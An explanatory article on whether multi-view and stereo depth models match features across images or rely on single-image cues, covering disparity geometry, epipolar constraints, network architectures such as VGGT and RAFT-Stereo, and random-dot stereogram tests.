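# Testing whether vision models match features across views or rely on single-image depth cues

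## How two images and one image each give depth

Depth estimation means working out how far away the surface at each pixel of an image is. Given two photographs of a scene taken from different positions, a program can find the same scene point in both and compute its distance from how far the point shifts between the two images. Finding these matching points is called cross-view matching, or correspondence. Given only one photograph, a program can still estimate depth from monocular cues, which are evidence within a single image, such as converging lines or one object covering part of another.

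Many current models take several images and could estimate depth either by matching features across them or from cues within a single image. Their output is a map of distances, which looks the same either way. The difference matters most when a scene looks unlike the training data, because the geometry of two views still holds but learned associations between appearance and distance may not. Researchers have therefore devised tests to tell the two methods apart, which require some geometry and some knowledge of how the models work inside.

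### Depth from disparity

The simplest case is a rectified stereo pair, in which two cameras sit side by side and point the same way. Real camera rigs only approximate this arrangement, so software warps their images to fit it. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that a scene point then falls on the same row in both images, so its position differs only horizontally. This offset, in pixels, is the disparity d.

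The depth formula follows from similar triangles. *StereoPilot* (2025), a paper on converting ordinary video to stereo, sets out the steps. Put the left camera at the origin and let a scene point lie X metres to the side and Z metres in front. With a focal length of f pixels, the point lands at x_l = fX/Z in the left image. The right camera sits B metres further along, a distance known as the baseline, so from there the point lies only X − B metres to the side and lands at x_r = f(X − B)/Z. Subtracting one from the other gives

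d = x_l − x_r = fB/Z, and therefore Z = fB/d.

The sideways position X cancels, so disparity depends only on depth. If f = 1000 pixels and B = 0.1 m, a disparity of 50 pixels means a depth of 1000 × 0.1 / 50 = 2 m, and a disparity of 25 pixels means 4 m. Nearer points shift more between the images, and a point at infinity does not shift.

The inverse relation also makes depth from matching much less precise at a distance. At 2 m, measuring a disparity of 49 pixels instead of 50 changes the depth estimate by about 4 cm. At 20 m, the true disparity is only 5 pixels, and measuring 4 gives an estimate of 25 m. For a small matching error, the depth error grows roughly with the square of the distance, so monocular cues can help a model more in the far parts of a scene.

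### The correspondence problem

Depth is easy to calculate once d is known, but finding d is hard because it requires deciding which pixel in the right image shows the same scene point as a given pixel in the left. This is called the correspondence problem.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* builds a basic solver called a block matcher. It takes a small patch around a pixel in the left image, slides it along the same row of the right image, and at each offset sums the squared differences in brightness between the two patches. The offset with the smallest sum is the estimated disparity. This works well on surfaces with distinctive markings. On a blank white wall, every offset gives nearly the same sum, so the minimum is unreliable. A picket fence produces several equally good minima, one per picket. Some scene points have no match because a nearer object hides them from one camera.

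Any method that outputs a depth for every pixel must also give depths where matching fails. A classical program fills these in from neighbouring pixels, assuming that surfaces are mostly smooth. A trained network can do that too, or it can use what it has learned about how walls and fences usually look and where they usually stand. So even a model that matches well will have some use for monocular cues.

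### Epipolar geometry

When two photographs are taken from arbitrary positions, matching pixels are generally not in the same row, but a similar restriction holds. A pixel in the first image gives the direction of the scene point but not its distance, so the point could be anywhere along a ray from the first camera. That ray projects to a line in the second image, called the epipolar line. The matching pixel must lie on this line, so there is no need to search the whole image.

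Hartley and Zisserman (2011), in *Epipolar Geometry and the Fundamental Matrix*, express the relation with a single 3 × 3 matrix of rank 2, the fundamental matrix F. Write each pixel as three numbers, (x, y, 1). For a pixel x1 in the first image, the product Fx1 gives the coefficients of its epipolar line in the second. If x2 is the matching pixel, it lies on that line, which in algebra reads

x2ᵀFx1 = 0.

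For a rectified pair, F has the rows (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 0). Multiplying out the epipolar constraint then gives y1 − y2 = 0, which is the same-row rule again.

The constraint is necessary for a match but not sufficient, because every pixel on the epipolar line satisfies it. A system could therefore encode F perfectly and still be unable to identify the correct point on the line. F depends on the cameras' internal parameters and their relative position and orientation, not on the shape of the scene. *Epipolar Geometry and the Fundamental Matrix* notes that a program can compute F from image matches alone, in general seven or more, without prior knowledge of the cameras. Because F describes a pair of images and not either one by itself, it is a natural target for probes, small models that researchers train to predict a quantity from another model's frozen internal features.

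In the one degenerate case, the two camera centres coincide, so the baseline is zero and F becomes the zero matrix. If a camera only rotates about its centre, many points can still be matched between the two images, but their displacement contains no depth information.

### Depth cues in a single image

Psychologists divide human depth cues into binocular cues, which need two viewpoints, and monocular ones. Vasiljevic (2022), in *Neural Camera Models*, names occlusion, shading, perspective and texture gradients among the monocular cues, and remarks that geometric computer vision traditionally studied the binocular kind. With two further cues that matter for photographs of streets and rooms, the main ones are:

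- Perspective: the rails of a straight railway track converge towards the horizon, so a narrower gap between them means a greater distance.
- Occlusion: a parked car covers the lower half of a shop door, so the car is nearer than the door.
- Texture gradient: cobblestones look smaller and more tightly packed towards the far end of a street.
- Shading: a white ball beside a lamp fades from bright to dark across its surface, where a flat disc would be evenly lit.
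- Height in the image: of two traffic cones on flat ground, the one whose base sits closer to the horizon is further away.
- Familiar size: an adult 1.7 m tall who spans 85 pixels in an image with f = 1000 pixels stands about 20 m away.

These cues give different information about depth. Occlusion gives the order of objects in depth but not their distances. Shading and texture mostly indicate how a surface curves or slants. Familiar size most directly gives distance in metres, but only if the viewer or model already has information about the object's actual size.

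The reason is that an object's size in an image depends on its real size divided by its distance from the camera. With a focal length of 1000 pixels, a car 1.5 m high at a distance of 10 m spans 1000 × 1.5 / 10 = 150 pixels. A toy car 15 cm high at 1 m also spans 150 pixels. If the street is scaled down with the car, the two photographs have identical shapes, including the same converging lines and occlusions. An unknown focal length adds further uncertainty, since at f = 2000 pixels the same 150-pixel car would be 20 m away. Depth from a single image is therefore uncertain in absolute scale unless outside knowledge fixes it. Vasiljevic reports that networks that learn single-image depth from unlabelled video normally recover it only up to an unknown scale factor, and need additional information, such as the camera's speed, to give depth in metres.

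A second camera at a known baseline distinguishes the real car from the toy. With B = 0.1 m, the real car has a disparity of 10 pixels and the toy 100. The baseline must be known because enlarging it and the scene together by a factor of ten leaves fB/Z and both images unchanged. Models given photographs from unknown camera positions face this ambiguity however many images they receive.

### How a model can use the second image

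Neural networks for depth estimation differ in how they use the second image. Of the four designs relevant here, three are stereo networks, which take a rectified pair of images and output a disparity map.

The least constrained design regresses disparity directly. In its simplest form, the network takes the left and right images stacked as one input, passes them through a series of convolutions (learned local filters), and outputs a disparity map. Training rewards correct disparities, but nothing in the design requires the network to compare the two images. It can reach the right answer by comparing pixels, by recognising cars and roads, or by some mixture. DispNet and MADNet are the usual examples, but *A Survey on Deep Stereo Matching in the Twenties* (Tosi, Bartolomei and Poggi, 2024) reports that networks built from ordinary two-dimensional convolutions typically include a correlation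 layer, which computes the similarity of left and right features at a range of offsets. DispNet exists both with and without this layer, so a test result for "DispNet" is hard to interpret without knowing which version the experimenters ran.

A second group of networks compares the two images explicitly, using a cost volume. *A Survey on Deep Learning Techniques for Stereo-based Depth Estimation* (2020) defines this as a table of size W × H × n, for an image W pixels wide and H pixels high and n candidate disparities. At full resolution, a 1000 × 500 image with 192 candidates gives 96 million entries. Each entry holds the cost of matching a pixel in the left image with the pixel on the same row of the right image, shifted by the candidate disparity. These costs correspond to the block matcher's sums, but the network computes them for every pixel at once and from learned features instead of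 raw brightness. It then smooths the table and finds the best disparity at each pixel.

RAFT-Stereo, an influential network of this kind, shows that a cost volume does not shut out monocular cues. As Tosi and colleagues describe it, the network extracts a feature vector for each pixel of both images and takes the dot product of every left vector with every right vector on the same row:

C(i, j, k) = Σ_h f(i, j, h) · g(i, k, h),

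where i is the row, j and k are columns in the left and right images, and h runs over the components of the vectors. The disparity map starts at zero everywhere. A recurrent module then looks up scores near the current estimate, adjusts it, and repeats. That module also receives features from a separate "context encoder", which processes the left image only. So the network has one path that carries comparisons between the images and another that carries the appearance of a single image, and the architecture alone does not determine how much each contributes to a given pixel.

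More recent stereo networks deliberately use more single-image information. They add features or depth estimates from a monocular depth model such as Depth Anything 2, which predicts depth from one photograph. A good single-image estimate helps on blank walls and behind occluding edges, where matching scores are useless. The networks learn in training how to combine this strong monocular signal with a strong matching signal. High accuracy is therefore even weaker evidence of matching for these networks than it is for RAFT-Stereo.

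Feed-forward multi-view models do not need a rectified pair. They take photographs from unknown positions and estimate the camera parameters and scene geometry in a single pass through a transformer. DUSt3R, an early example, processes two images at a time, and larger collections need a further optimisation step to fuse the pairwise results. VGGT, by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), accepts from one to hundreds of images. It has about 1.2 billion parameters and predicts camera parameters, depth maps, 3D points and features for tracking points across images. Wang and colleagues handle the scale ambiguity by dividing each training scene by the average distance of its points from the first camera, so the model learns to output depth in that unit and not in metres.

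### Frame-wise and global attention

VGGT first uses DINO, a pretrained image network, to turn each image into a set of tokens, which are vectors that each represent one small patch. It then adds a camera token and four auxiliary "register" tokens to each image's set. The first image, whose camera defines the coordinate system, gets its own versions of these added tokens. All the tokens then pass through layers of self-attention, without a cost volume.

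In self-attention, each token produces a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The weight that token i gives to token j depends on the dot product of i's query with j's key, and the weights that i gives are normalised to sum to one. Token i then receives the weighted average of all the value vectors. If a patch on a chair leg in one image gave nearly all its weight to the patch on the same chair leg in another image, the layer would be doing something close to cross-view matching.

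VGGT alternates between two kinds of attention, with 24 layers of each. In frame-wise attention, a token draws only on tokens from its own image, while in global attention it draws on tokens from all images. With two images of K tokens each, a frame-wise layer computes two K × K tables of weights, and a global layer computes one 2K × 2K table. The two off-diagonal blocks of the larger table, which hold the weights between the two images, are the only places in the main network where one view can affect the other. VGGT predicts each image's depth map from that image's own tokens, so any information from the other view must have reached those tokens in a global layer.

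These layers allow the model to match features across images but do not force it to. They do not restrict attention to epipolar lines, and they might equally carry rough information about the room or its overall scale. VGGT does compare features explicitly in its tracking module, which correlates the feature at a chosen point with the feature maps of all the other images. Wang and colleagues train this module jointly with the rest of the model, so the shared features must support matching to some extent, but the depth output does not pass through the tracking module.

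Depth Anything 3, by Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), gives views less opportunity to interact. The first two thirds of its layers attend only within each image, and the last third alternate between cross-view and within-view attention. Given a single image, it works as a monocular depth model with no extra computation. Its training also relies on single-image depth, because the detailed labels for real photographs come from a teacher model that estimates depth from one image. These labels are aligned with whatever measured depth exists.

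*Review of Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives two accounts of how these models recover geometry. In one, a transformer establishes dense correspondences, and a later stage infers cameras and geometry from them. In the other, the models are robust because learned priors, such as the flatness of surfaces and the typical distance of the sky, yield plausible geometry where conventional matching fails. Both accounts may be true of the same model in different parts of the same image. The architecture alone doesn't establish either one, and the review reports no experiment that measures how much correspondences and priors each contribute.

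### Why accuracy does not separate the two

In ordinary scenes the two sources of depth agree, because the same physical layout produces both. Take a car 1.5 m high at 20 m, seen with focal length f = 1000 pixels and baseline B = 0.1 m. The car spans 75 pixels, which implies a depth of 20 m if its real height is familiar. Its disparity is 5 pixels, which also implies 20 m. A benchmark that compares the model's answer with a laser measurement gives the same score whichever source the model used. Adding thousands more street scenes does not reveal which one it used, because the two sources agree in those scenes too.

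Comparisons with classical software have the same problem. COLMAP and GLOMAP reconstruct scenes by explicitly matching features and then solving for the cameras. On HiRoom, a set of indoor scenes, Lin and colleagues report a score for relative camera rotation and translation of 13.0 for COLMAP and 81.7 for the largest Depth Anything 3 model. On DTU, where the views are dense and the surfaces well textured, GLOMAP scores 96.8 and the Depth Anything 3 model 85.6. They attribute the classical programs' weakness to sparse views and textureless regions, where matching becomes unreliable. That explains why COLMAP scores poorly on HiRoom but not why the transformer does well, since it may match features better than COLMAP or have less need to match them.

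Some examples show a model producing geometry that could not have come from matching. Wang and colleagues present a VGGT reconstruction from two photographs with no overlap, and another of the scene in an oil painting. These selected examples establish only that VGGT can do without matches when there are none. They don't show whether it uses matches when two photographs overlap. Testing that requires inputs for which matching and single-image cues give different depths, or for which only one of them gives any depth. Random-dot stereograms, for example, are pairs of dot patterns in which only the displacement of the dots carries depth.

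## What it means for a model to match features across views

A test of matching needs a definition that a model can fail to meet. One workable definition is that a model matches a point across views if its depth estimate for that point changes when the corresponding point in the other image moves, while neither image alone becomes more informative about depth.

Suppose a stereo pair shows only random specks, with a focal length of 1000 pixels and a baseline of 0.1 m. A patch of specks in the left image appears 50 pixels further left in the right image, which puts it 2 m away. The experimenter then moves the patch another 5 pixels left in the right image and fills the gap with new specks. The disparity is now 55 pixels and the depth 1.82 m, but each image on its own still shows only specks. A model that matches features across the two images will move its depth estimate for the patch about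 18 cm closer, which a model that doesn't compare them has no basis for doing.

Both parts of the definition are necessary. If the experimenter blanks the second image, the output may change because the training data contained no blank images, which is not evidence of matching. If the experimenter slides a mug sideways in the right-hand photograph, the mug covers a different part of the table, which changes the occlusion cues within that photograph. The response should also have the right size and direction, so an extra 5 pixels of disparity should raise the model's disparity estimate by about 5 pixels. In scenes where disparity and single-image cues disagree, experimenters can use the size of the response to calculate a weight for each cue.

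Models such as VGGT, which estimate the cameras as well as the scene, need a slightly different test. If every counterpart moves together, the model can account for the shift by estimating a different camera position. The experimenter therefore has to move only one region's counterparts along their epipolar lines and check whether that region's depth changes relative to its surroundings.

### Ability, reliance and mechanism

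The statement that a model matches features across views can mean three things. A claim of ability means that the model can match features when no other cues help. A claim of reliance means that its output depends on matching in ordinary scenes. A claim of mechanism means that identified internal parts carry out the matching. None of these claims implies another, as three hypothetical networks show.

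- **Ability only.** A network trains on speck patterns and on street photographs. It learns to match specks, but on streets it recognises cars and roads and ignores the right image. The matching is spread over so many units that researchers cannot pick out the ones responsible.
- **Reliance only.** A network uses perspective to get a rough depth, then searches the right image within a few pixels of the expected position. On a street, moving a counterpart by 2 pixels changes the estimate by 2. On specks the rough depth is arbitrary, the search covers the wrong place, and the network fails. Here too, researchers cannot find the units involved.
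- **Mechanism only.** A transformer contains attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, which match points across images. It uses the matches only to work out where the cameras were, and takes each depth map from one image. Researchers can find these heads and switch them off, and the depth maps stay the same.

If researchers located the matching units in the network that ignores the right image on streets, that network would have ability and mechanism but still no reliance. If they located them in the network with the narrow search, it would have reliance and mechanism but not ability. A commercial stereo network with secret weights could pass every behavioural test, but its mechanism would remain unknown. The block matcher has all three properties, since it only compares patches and anyone can find the line of code that does so. A depth model that takes a single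 photograph has none of them.

Evidence on VGGT suggests that a model can match points across views without relying mainly on those matches for depth. Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, found attention heads that match points, and disabling four of them in one layer badly damaged the model's camera estimates. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, tested depth models on flat pictures and screens that look three-dimensional. VGGT's disparity was off by more than 3 pixels on 44.9% of pixels, compared with 43.2% for Depth Anything 2, which sees only one image, and 13.2% for RAFT-Stereo. The comparison with RAFT-Stereo is uneven because VGGT's depth has no fixed scale, and converting it to disparity can add error. Still, a model that relied mainly on matching for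 depth should have done better than a single-image model on this test.

Research on image classifiers gives reason to be cautious about extending results from illusions to ordinary scenes. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that a model can depend heavily on a feature in natural images even if it follows another feature when the two conflict. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) likewise treats conflict tests as measuring which cue dominates when cues disagree, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. On Booster, a dataset with many shiny and transparent objects, Yao and colleagues report scores of 23.4% for VGGT and 37.0% for Depth Anything 2. The second image may well be helping VGGT, but the two models differ in too many other ways for the scores to prove it.

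### What resembles matching

Semantic pairing is one process that produces much the same behaviour as matching without meeting the definition. In a dining room with four identical chairs, a model may pair a leg of one chair with a leg of another. The patches look alike and belong to the same kind of part, but they show different scene points, so the offset between them gives a wrong depth. If every object in the scene is distinctive, semantic and geometric pairing give the same answer, so telling them apart requires a scene with duplicates.

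Real models pair patches that are merely similar as well as patches that show the same 3D point. Stary, Gaubil and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Multi-View Transformers*, studied the decoder of a DUSt3R variant, where the two images exchange information. In a scene with similar chairs, the decoder's early blocks pair patches of similar appearance or meaning, and later blocks pair patches that show the same 3D point. Over a larger set of indoor image pairs, the share of pairings within 16 pixels of the true match rises from 40% to over 60% across the first six blocks. VGGT's early layers also pair chair legs regardless of which chair they belong to.

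Zhong, Loop and colleagues (2020), in *Displacement-Invariant Cost Computation for Efficient Stereo Matching*, use the term "context mapping" for a different substitute, in which a network learns which disparities usually go with which scenery. A little geometry explains why this can work so well on roads. Suppose a level camera sits at height h above a flat road. A road pixel v rows below the horizon then lies at depth Z = fh/v. Putting this into d = fB/Z gives

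d = Bv/h.

The focal length cancels, so on a given car the disparity of a road pixel depends only on its row. With the cameras 0.5 m apart and 1.5 m above the road, a road pixel 150 rows below the horizon always has a disparity of 50 pixels. A network trained on footage from that car can learn this rule and predict the correct disparity without using the right image. Its predictions will be wrong if the cameras are mounted higher or further apart.

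A model can also work out each camera's viewpoint from its image alone. If one photograph shows a car's bonnet and another shows its left side, a model familiar with the shape of cars can infer that the camera has moved about a quarter of the way round the car, without matching any points between the images. The two viewpoints together determine the epipolar geometry, so finding an accurate fundamental matrix inside a model does not prove that it matched features.

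Finally, a model may take the shape of the whole scene from one image and use the other only to set the overall scale. Changing the second image might then turn depths of 2 m and 4 m into 3 m and 6 m. The output responds to the second view, but the ratio between the two depths stays the same even when the experimenter moves only one of the objects in that view.

*Independent Samples, Correlated Variance A Learnable Cross-View Cue in Path-Traced Stereo Data* (2026) shows that a small network can match the two views of a synthetic pair using rendering noise. This meets the definition of matching features across views, but it is of little use because photographs do not contain rendering noise.

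### Blank walls, fences and hidden points

The definition can't be applied to the middle of a blank white wall, because moving a white patch to another part of the wall leaves the image unchanged. No test can therefore show that a model matched the middle. A model may match the wall's edges and fill in the surface between them. If so, moving the edges' counterparts in the other view should change the predicted depth in the middle. If that depth doesn't change, it came from single-image cues.

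Matching only partly determines the disparity of a repeating pattern such as a picket fence. Suppose the pickets repeat every 12 pixels and the views match equally well at disparities of 8, 20 and 32 pixels. With f = 1000 and B = 0.1 m, these disparities correspond to depths of 12.5 m, 5 m and 3.1 m. The model needs another cue to choose among them, perhaps the height of the fence in the image. Moving the fence by 3 pixels in one view should still change the estimated disparity by 3 pixels, so a model can pass this test even if most of its accuracy depends on a monocular cue.

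Bratulić and colleagues tried a harder version with identical objects arranged in a circle. VGGT did better than classical programs when uneven lighting made it possible to tell the objects apart. With symmetrical lighting, every method failed because nothing in the images distinguished the objects.

A point visible in only one image has no counterpart to move, so the model must get any depth it gives that point from something other than matching. The model may still appear to have matched it. Bratulić and colleagues covered small regions of one image with white patches and counted the attention heads in VGGT that still linked the hidden points to their correct positions, and about half did. These heads cannot have compared the appearance of the two points, because one was covered. The researchers suggest that the model fills in the missing content, possibly because its pretrained image network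 learned to reconstruct masked patches. Attention to the correct position is therefore weaker evidence of matching than it appears.

The hardest case is a model that matches points to find the cameras but takes the shape of surfaces from one image. DUSt3R may partly do this. Stary and colleagues trained small probes to predict 3D points from the features of single patches. They found that the features already contain a strong estimate of the first view's geometry before any information passes between the two images. The decoder's cross-attention layers, which connect the two images, then pull patches of the second view towards their counterparts in the first.

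The researchers then measured the error in the second view's shape, after correcting for its position and orientation. The self-attention layers, which work within one image, account for a 94% reduction in this error, while the cross-attention layers increase it by 11%. These results are consistent with the model using matches to position the views and single-image processing to produce much of the shape. But the self-attention layers work on patches that cross-attention has just moved, so the matches may still influence the shape indirectly.

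A claim about matching therefore has to name which of the model's outputs depends on it. When Bratulić and colleagues disabled VGGT's matching heads, they measured error using a fundamental matrix computed from the predicted cameras. Their result supports the claim that VGGT uses these heads to estimate cameras, but it doesn't show whether the depth maps also depend on them.

### The argument from accuracy

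With these distinctions, it is possible to locate the error in a common inference. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The model receives two views and estimates depth accurately.
2. Accurate estimates require sufficient information about depth.
3. One view does not contain sufficient information.
4. The only way to get the missing information from the other view is to match points.
5. Therefore the model matches points.

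Premise 3 holds for arbitrary scenes, as the photographs of the real car and the toy car showed, but it fails for benchmark scenes. Their cars are of normal size, their roads are flat, and often the same camera rig recorded all of them. A network that has learned these regularities can get enough information from a single view.

Zhong and colleagues list MADNet's error on KITTI 2015, a benchmark of street scenes filmed from a car, as 4.66% of pixels. On their random-dot stereograms, its disparity was off by more than 3 pixels on 98.3% of pixels, compared with 2.9% for their own network. However, their network was trained with the correct answers for the dot patterns, while MADNet adapted without them. Zhong and colleagues infer that networks that do well on benchmarks but fail on dots most likely rely on monocular cues. The result doesn't establish this. It shows that MADNet couldn't reliably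 match the dots, but a network that matches features only within a narrow search guided by perspective would also fail on them.

If we replace premise 3 with the observation that a model does better with two views than with one, the conclusion depends on premise 4, which is also doubtful. The second view could have helped by supplying the overall scale, or by showing a viewpoint that the model recognised without pairing any points.

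### The case for using both

A multi-view model can have good reason to rely on monocular cues. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MONO3R*, argue that it should use a single-image model's output wherever matching fails, including in dim light and on thin structures such as pipes. Their system, Mono3R, runs DUSt3R on a pair of photographs and a monocular model, MoGe, on each photograph separately. It rotates, scales and shifts MoGe's 3D points to fit DUSt3R's as closely as possible. Severe discrepancies remain, so a small recurrent network uses both sets of points to correct DUSt3R's.

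On 7Scenes, a set of indoor scenes, DUSt3R scored 0.576 for its camera estimates and Mono3R scored 0.728, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better. The reconstructed surfaces improved less, with the mean distance from reconstructed points to the true surface falling from 0.060 to 0.055. On the outdoor scenes of ETH3D, the camera score fell from 0.520 to 0.511. Training also adjusted the last layers of DUSt3R itself, so the gains may not come from monocular cues alone.

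The paper describes DUSt3R as fundamentally a matching method and cites its errors on plain surfaces as evidence. But a weak single-image estimate would also explain those errors, and Stary and colleagues found that geometry is present before the views interact, which makes the description doubtful. There is a practical case for adding a better monocular source whether or not the description is correct.

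Moving objects strengthen that case, because even a perfect match gives the wrong depth for them. Suppose a camera with f = 1000 pixels moves 1 m to the right between two frames, while a car 20 m away moves 0.5 m in the same direction. The car shifts by 25 pixels instead of 50, so the formula gives a depth of 40 m. Li, Gong and colleagues (2023) compared a network that used matching scores with one that used a single image in *Learning to Fuse Monocular and Multi-view Cues for Multi-frame Depth Estimation*. The matching network was more accurate overall but less accurate on moving objects. A network that fused both cues cut the error on moving objects by 21.3% relative to the best earlier method.

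Combining stereo matching with single-image depth cues is older than deep stereo networks. Trinh (2010), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Recovery of Scene Geometry from Images*, improved a stereo program by adding texture cues for surface slant. Recent systems still combine the two. *MonoMVSNet* (2025) uses monocular depth to choose which depths to test near object edges, and *FeCoSplat* (2026) runs a monocular branch beside its matching branch.

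A system that combines matching with single-image depth cues can still use matching where it works. Yao and colleagues built one that uses a vision-language model, trained on images and text, to help choose between the two sources in each region. On transparent objects, where light from behind the surface confuses matching, the share of pixels with errors above 3 pixels fell from 72.4% with matching alone to 47.8% with the full system. On the flat pictures and screens, the full system's share was 15.7%, close to RAFT-Stereo's 13.2%, although training on similar illusions will have helped.

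## Random-dot stereograms, which remove single-image cues

Each image in a random-dot stereogram looks like the static on an untuned television. Versions of the technique date from 1919, but Béla Julesz made it important after he began turning the output of random number generators into images at Bell Labs around 1956 to look for hidden regularities. Two identical patterns looked like a flat surface through a stereoscope, which shows one image to each eye. When he shifted a square region of one pattern slightly sideways, the square appeared to rise out of the page.

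The square is not visible in either pattern alone, so a viewer can find it only by comparing the two. Julesz showed that people can see depth without recognising any object and without perspective, shading or any other cue in one eye's view. The same stimulus can test whether a vision model is able to match features across views.

### How to make one

The construction takes four steps. In this example, it produces a pair of 400 × 400 pixel images, with a square in front of a flat background.

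1. Fill the left image with dots, making each pixel black or white at random with equal probability.
2. Copy every pixel into the right image 20 pixels further left, which gives the whole pattern a disparity of 20 pixels. This leaves 20 empty columns at the right-hand edge, so fill them with new random dots.
3. Choose a square in the left image, say columns 150 to 249 and the same rows. Copy it into the right image again, this time 24 pixels further left, so that it lands on columns 126 to 225.
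4. The earlier copy of the square occupied columns 130 to 229, so the move uncovers columns 226 to 229. Fill this strip with new random dots.

With a focal length of 1000 pixels and a baseline of 0.1 m, the background lies at 100 / 20 = 5.0 m and the square at 100 / 24 = 4.17 m. A model that matches dots correctly should predict that the square is 83 cm in front of the background. As in a real scene, each camera sees four columns of background beside the square that the square hides from the other camera.

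Every pixel of the right image is either a new random dot or a copy of a pixel in the left image, and no left pixel is copied twice. The right image on its own is therefore exactly as random as the left, and no program can locate the square from one image except by guessing. This depends on filling the strip correctly in step 4. Leaving the strip black would reveal one edge of the square. If the old dots stayed there, they would duplicate the four columns next to them, and a network could learn to detect the repetition.

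The disparities and the position of the square should also vary from pair to pair, and the square should be scored separately. In this example, a model that output a disparity of 20 pixels everywhere would be right on 94% of the image without matching any dots.

### Control stimuli

A correct answer on ordinary random-dot stereograms is stronger evidence that a model matches features across views if the model also responds sensibly when the experimenter weakens or breaks the match between the images.

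The simplest control uses uncorrelated dots, generated independently for each image, so no dot has a true counterpart and the pair contains no depth information. A matching model should produce noise or a featureless default. If it still outputs a square, it may have learned where squares usually appear in its training pairs.

To make a partly correlated stereogram, the experimenter replaces a share of the dots in one image of a normal stereogram with new ones. Performance should fall gradually as that share grows, and we can estimate where it should collapse. Suppose a matcher compares patches of 7 × 7 dots at 192 candidate disparities. Two unrelated patches agree on about half of their 49 dots, but the best of so many wrong candidates will agree on about 34. The true match agrees on all 49 in a normal stereogram and on about 37 when half the dots have been replaced, so it should still win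 narrowly. If only a fifth of the original dots remain, the true match agrees on about 29 and usually loses. A matcher that compared 21 × 21 patches would usually still find it. The level of correlation at which a model fails therefore gives a rough idea of how large an area it combines information over.

Another control swaps black and white dots within the square in one of the two images and leaves the background unchanged. No ordinary surface looks like this, so the square has no correct depth. A block matcher that sums squared differences in brightness gets the largest possible sum at the true disparity of 24 pixels, so it picks an accidental match at another disparity. A network that compares the positions of edges, regardless of which side is dark, could still output 4.17 m. A square in the depth map, at either normal or reversed depth, would be evidence that the model compares the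 images, because neither image contains a square on its own.

### What people see in contrast-reversed dots

Zhaoping (2025), in *Vision*, reviews experiments on human vision that use a disc of dots in front of a surrounding ring. Many neurons in V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, respond most strongly to a particular disparity. When the disc's dots have reversed contrast, these neurons signal the opposite depth, as if the disc were behind the ring.

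A simplified version of the standard model of these neurons explains the reversal. A white dot counts as +1 and a black dot as −1. The neuron takes a signal L from one eye and a signal R from the other, at positions that differ by its preferred disparity, and responds with (L + R)². Matching dots at that disparity give (1 + 1)² = 4, and unrelated dots give 2 on average. Contrast-reversed dots give (1 − 1)² = 0, which is less than unrelated dots give. A neuron that prefers the opposite disparity now responds more strongly, so a later stage that compares the two neurons will get the depth order backwards.

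People looking directly at such a stereogram nevertheless see no clear depth order, although the reversed depth appears in peripheral vision. Zhaoping attributes this difference to feedback. In this theory, later visual areas check the proposed depth against the separate signals from each eye and reject it, but mainly at the centre of gaze. The check should take time, so an experiment tried to disrupt it by showing observers a sequence of stereograms with new dots every 10 milliseconds. With normal dots, observers reported the depth order correctly in almost every trial. With contrast-reversed dots, they reported the reversed order in most trials, even in central vision. This fits the theory, although the theory's author wrote the review and the effect of timing could have other explanations.

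Liu, Lu and Kang (2026), in *Old Matches, New Frames*, reanalysed 240 accuracy scores from 10 observers in one of these experiments. In central vision, accuracy on contrast-reversed dots fell below chance as the dots changed faster. They compared nine models of how the visual system combines evidence over time. The best-fitting models discount evidence for a match that the two images do not support, but only if the dots that produced that evidence are still on screen at the time of the check. This reduced the error in predicting accuracy at untested refresh rates from 12.6 to 10.3 percentage points. The data do not establish that the brain tracks individual dots, because a rule based only on the refresh rate did equally well.

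The same work suggests a test for models that process stereo video. Partway through a dot movie, the experimenter leaves the left image as it is and rebuilds the right image with the opposite disparity. In a simulation, a classical matcher that added up its scores over time was right on 94% of pixels while the disparity stayed constant, compared with 69% for one that treated each frame separately. After the switch, the first matcher's accuracy fell to 45% and took 50 milliseconds to recover. A video network with a long memory could also output depth based on earlier matches, and a static stereogram would not reveal this. Liu and colleagues recommend their stimuli for testing video stereo networks but did not test a trained one.

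### Random-dot tests of stereo networks

Zhong and colleagues took up random dots in 2020 because they wanted to know whether fast stereo networks match pixels or rely on context mapping, the learned link between scenery and disparity. Their own network's design makes context mapping difficult. It computes the cost of matching pixel p at disparity d as

c(p, d) = g(f(I_L(p)), f(I_R(p − d))),

where f extracts features from each image and g is a small network that compares them. The same g handles every candidate disparity separately and never receives the value of d. It therefore has no direct way to learn that pixels near the bottom of a street scene usually have a disparity of 50. A later refinement stage does receive the left image, so the design does not exclude single-image cues altogether.

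Their dataset has 2,000 frames, with 1,800 for training and 200 for testing. The paper does not give the dot size, the range of disparities or the shapes. They trained their network on the dots for 200 epochs, or complete passes through the training set, using the true disparities. The comparison network, MADNet, adapted for 200 epochs without them. The scores were:

| Network | Mean error | Off by more than 1 pixel | More than 2 pixels | More than 3 pixels |
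|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADNet | 51.21 pixels | 99.42% | 98.84% | 98.26% |
| Network by Zhong and colleagues | 1.02 pixels | 5.45% | 3.59% | 2.93% |

MADNet did poorly, with a mean error slightly above 48 pixels. A program that answered 96 everywhere would have had a mean error of 48 pixels if the true disparities had been spread evenly from 0 to 192 pixels.

The unequal training may explain much of this. MADNet adapts by using its disparity map to predict one image from the other, then reducing the difference in brightness between the predicted and actual images. In a photograph, brightness usually changes gradually, so a disparity that is nearly right gives a smaller difference than one that is far off. With single-pixel random dots, a disparity wrong by 1 pixel mismatches about half the dots, and so does one wrong by 50, so the network gets almost no indication of which way to adjust.

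An earlier test makes that explanation incomplete. In *Open-World Stereo Video Matching with Deep RNN*, Zhong, Li and Dai (2018) built OpenStereoNet, which also learns by predicting one image from the other and never receives true disparities, yet it recovered the depth in a random-dot pair. Unlike a network that regresses disparity directly, it lines up left and right features at every candidate disparity before estimating depth, so the correct candidate is always among those it evaluates. This may be why it could learn from dots. However, the evidence is a single illustrated example without scores, and the two networks differ in other ways.

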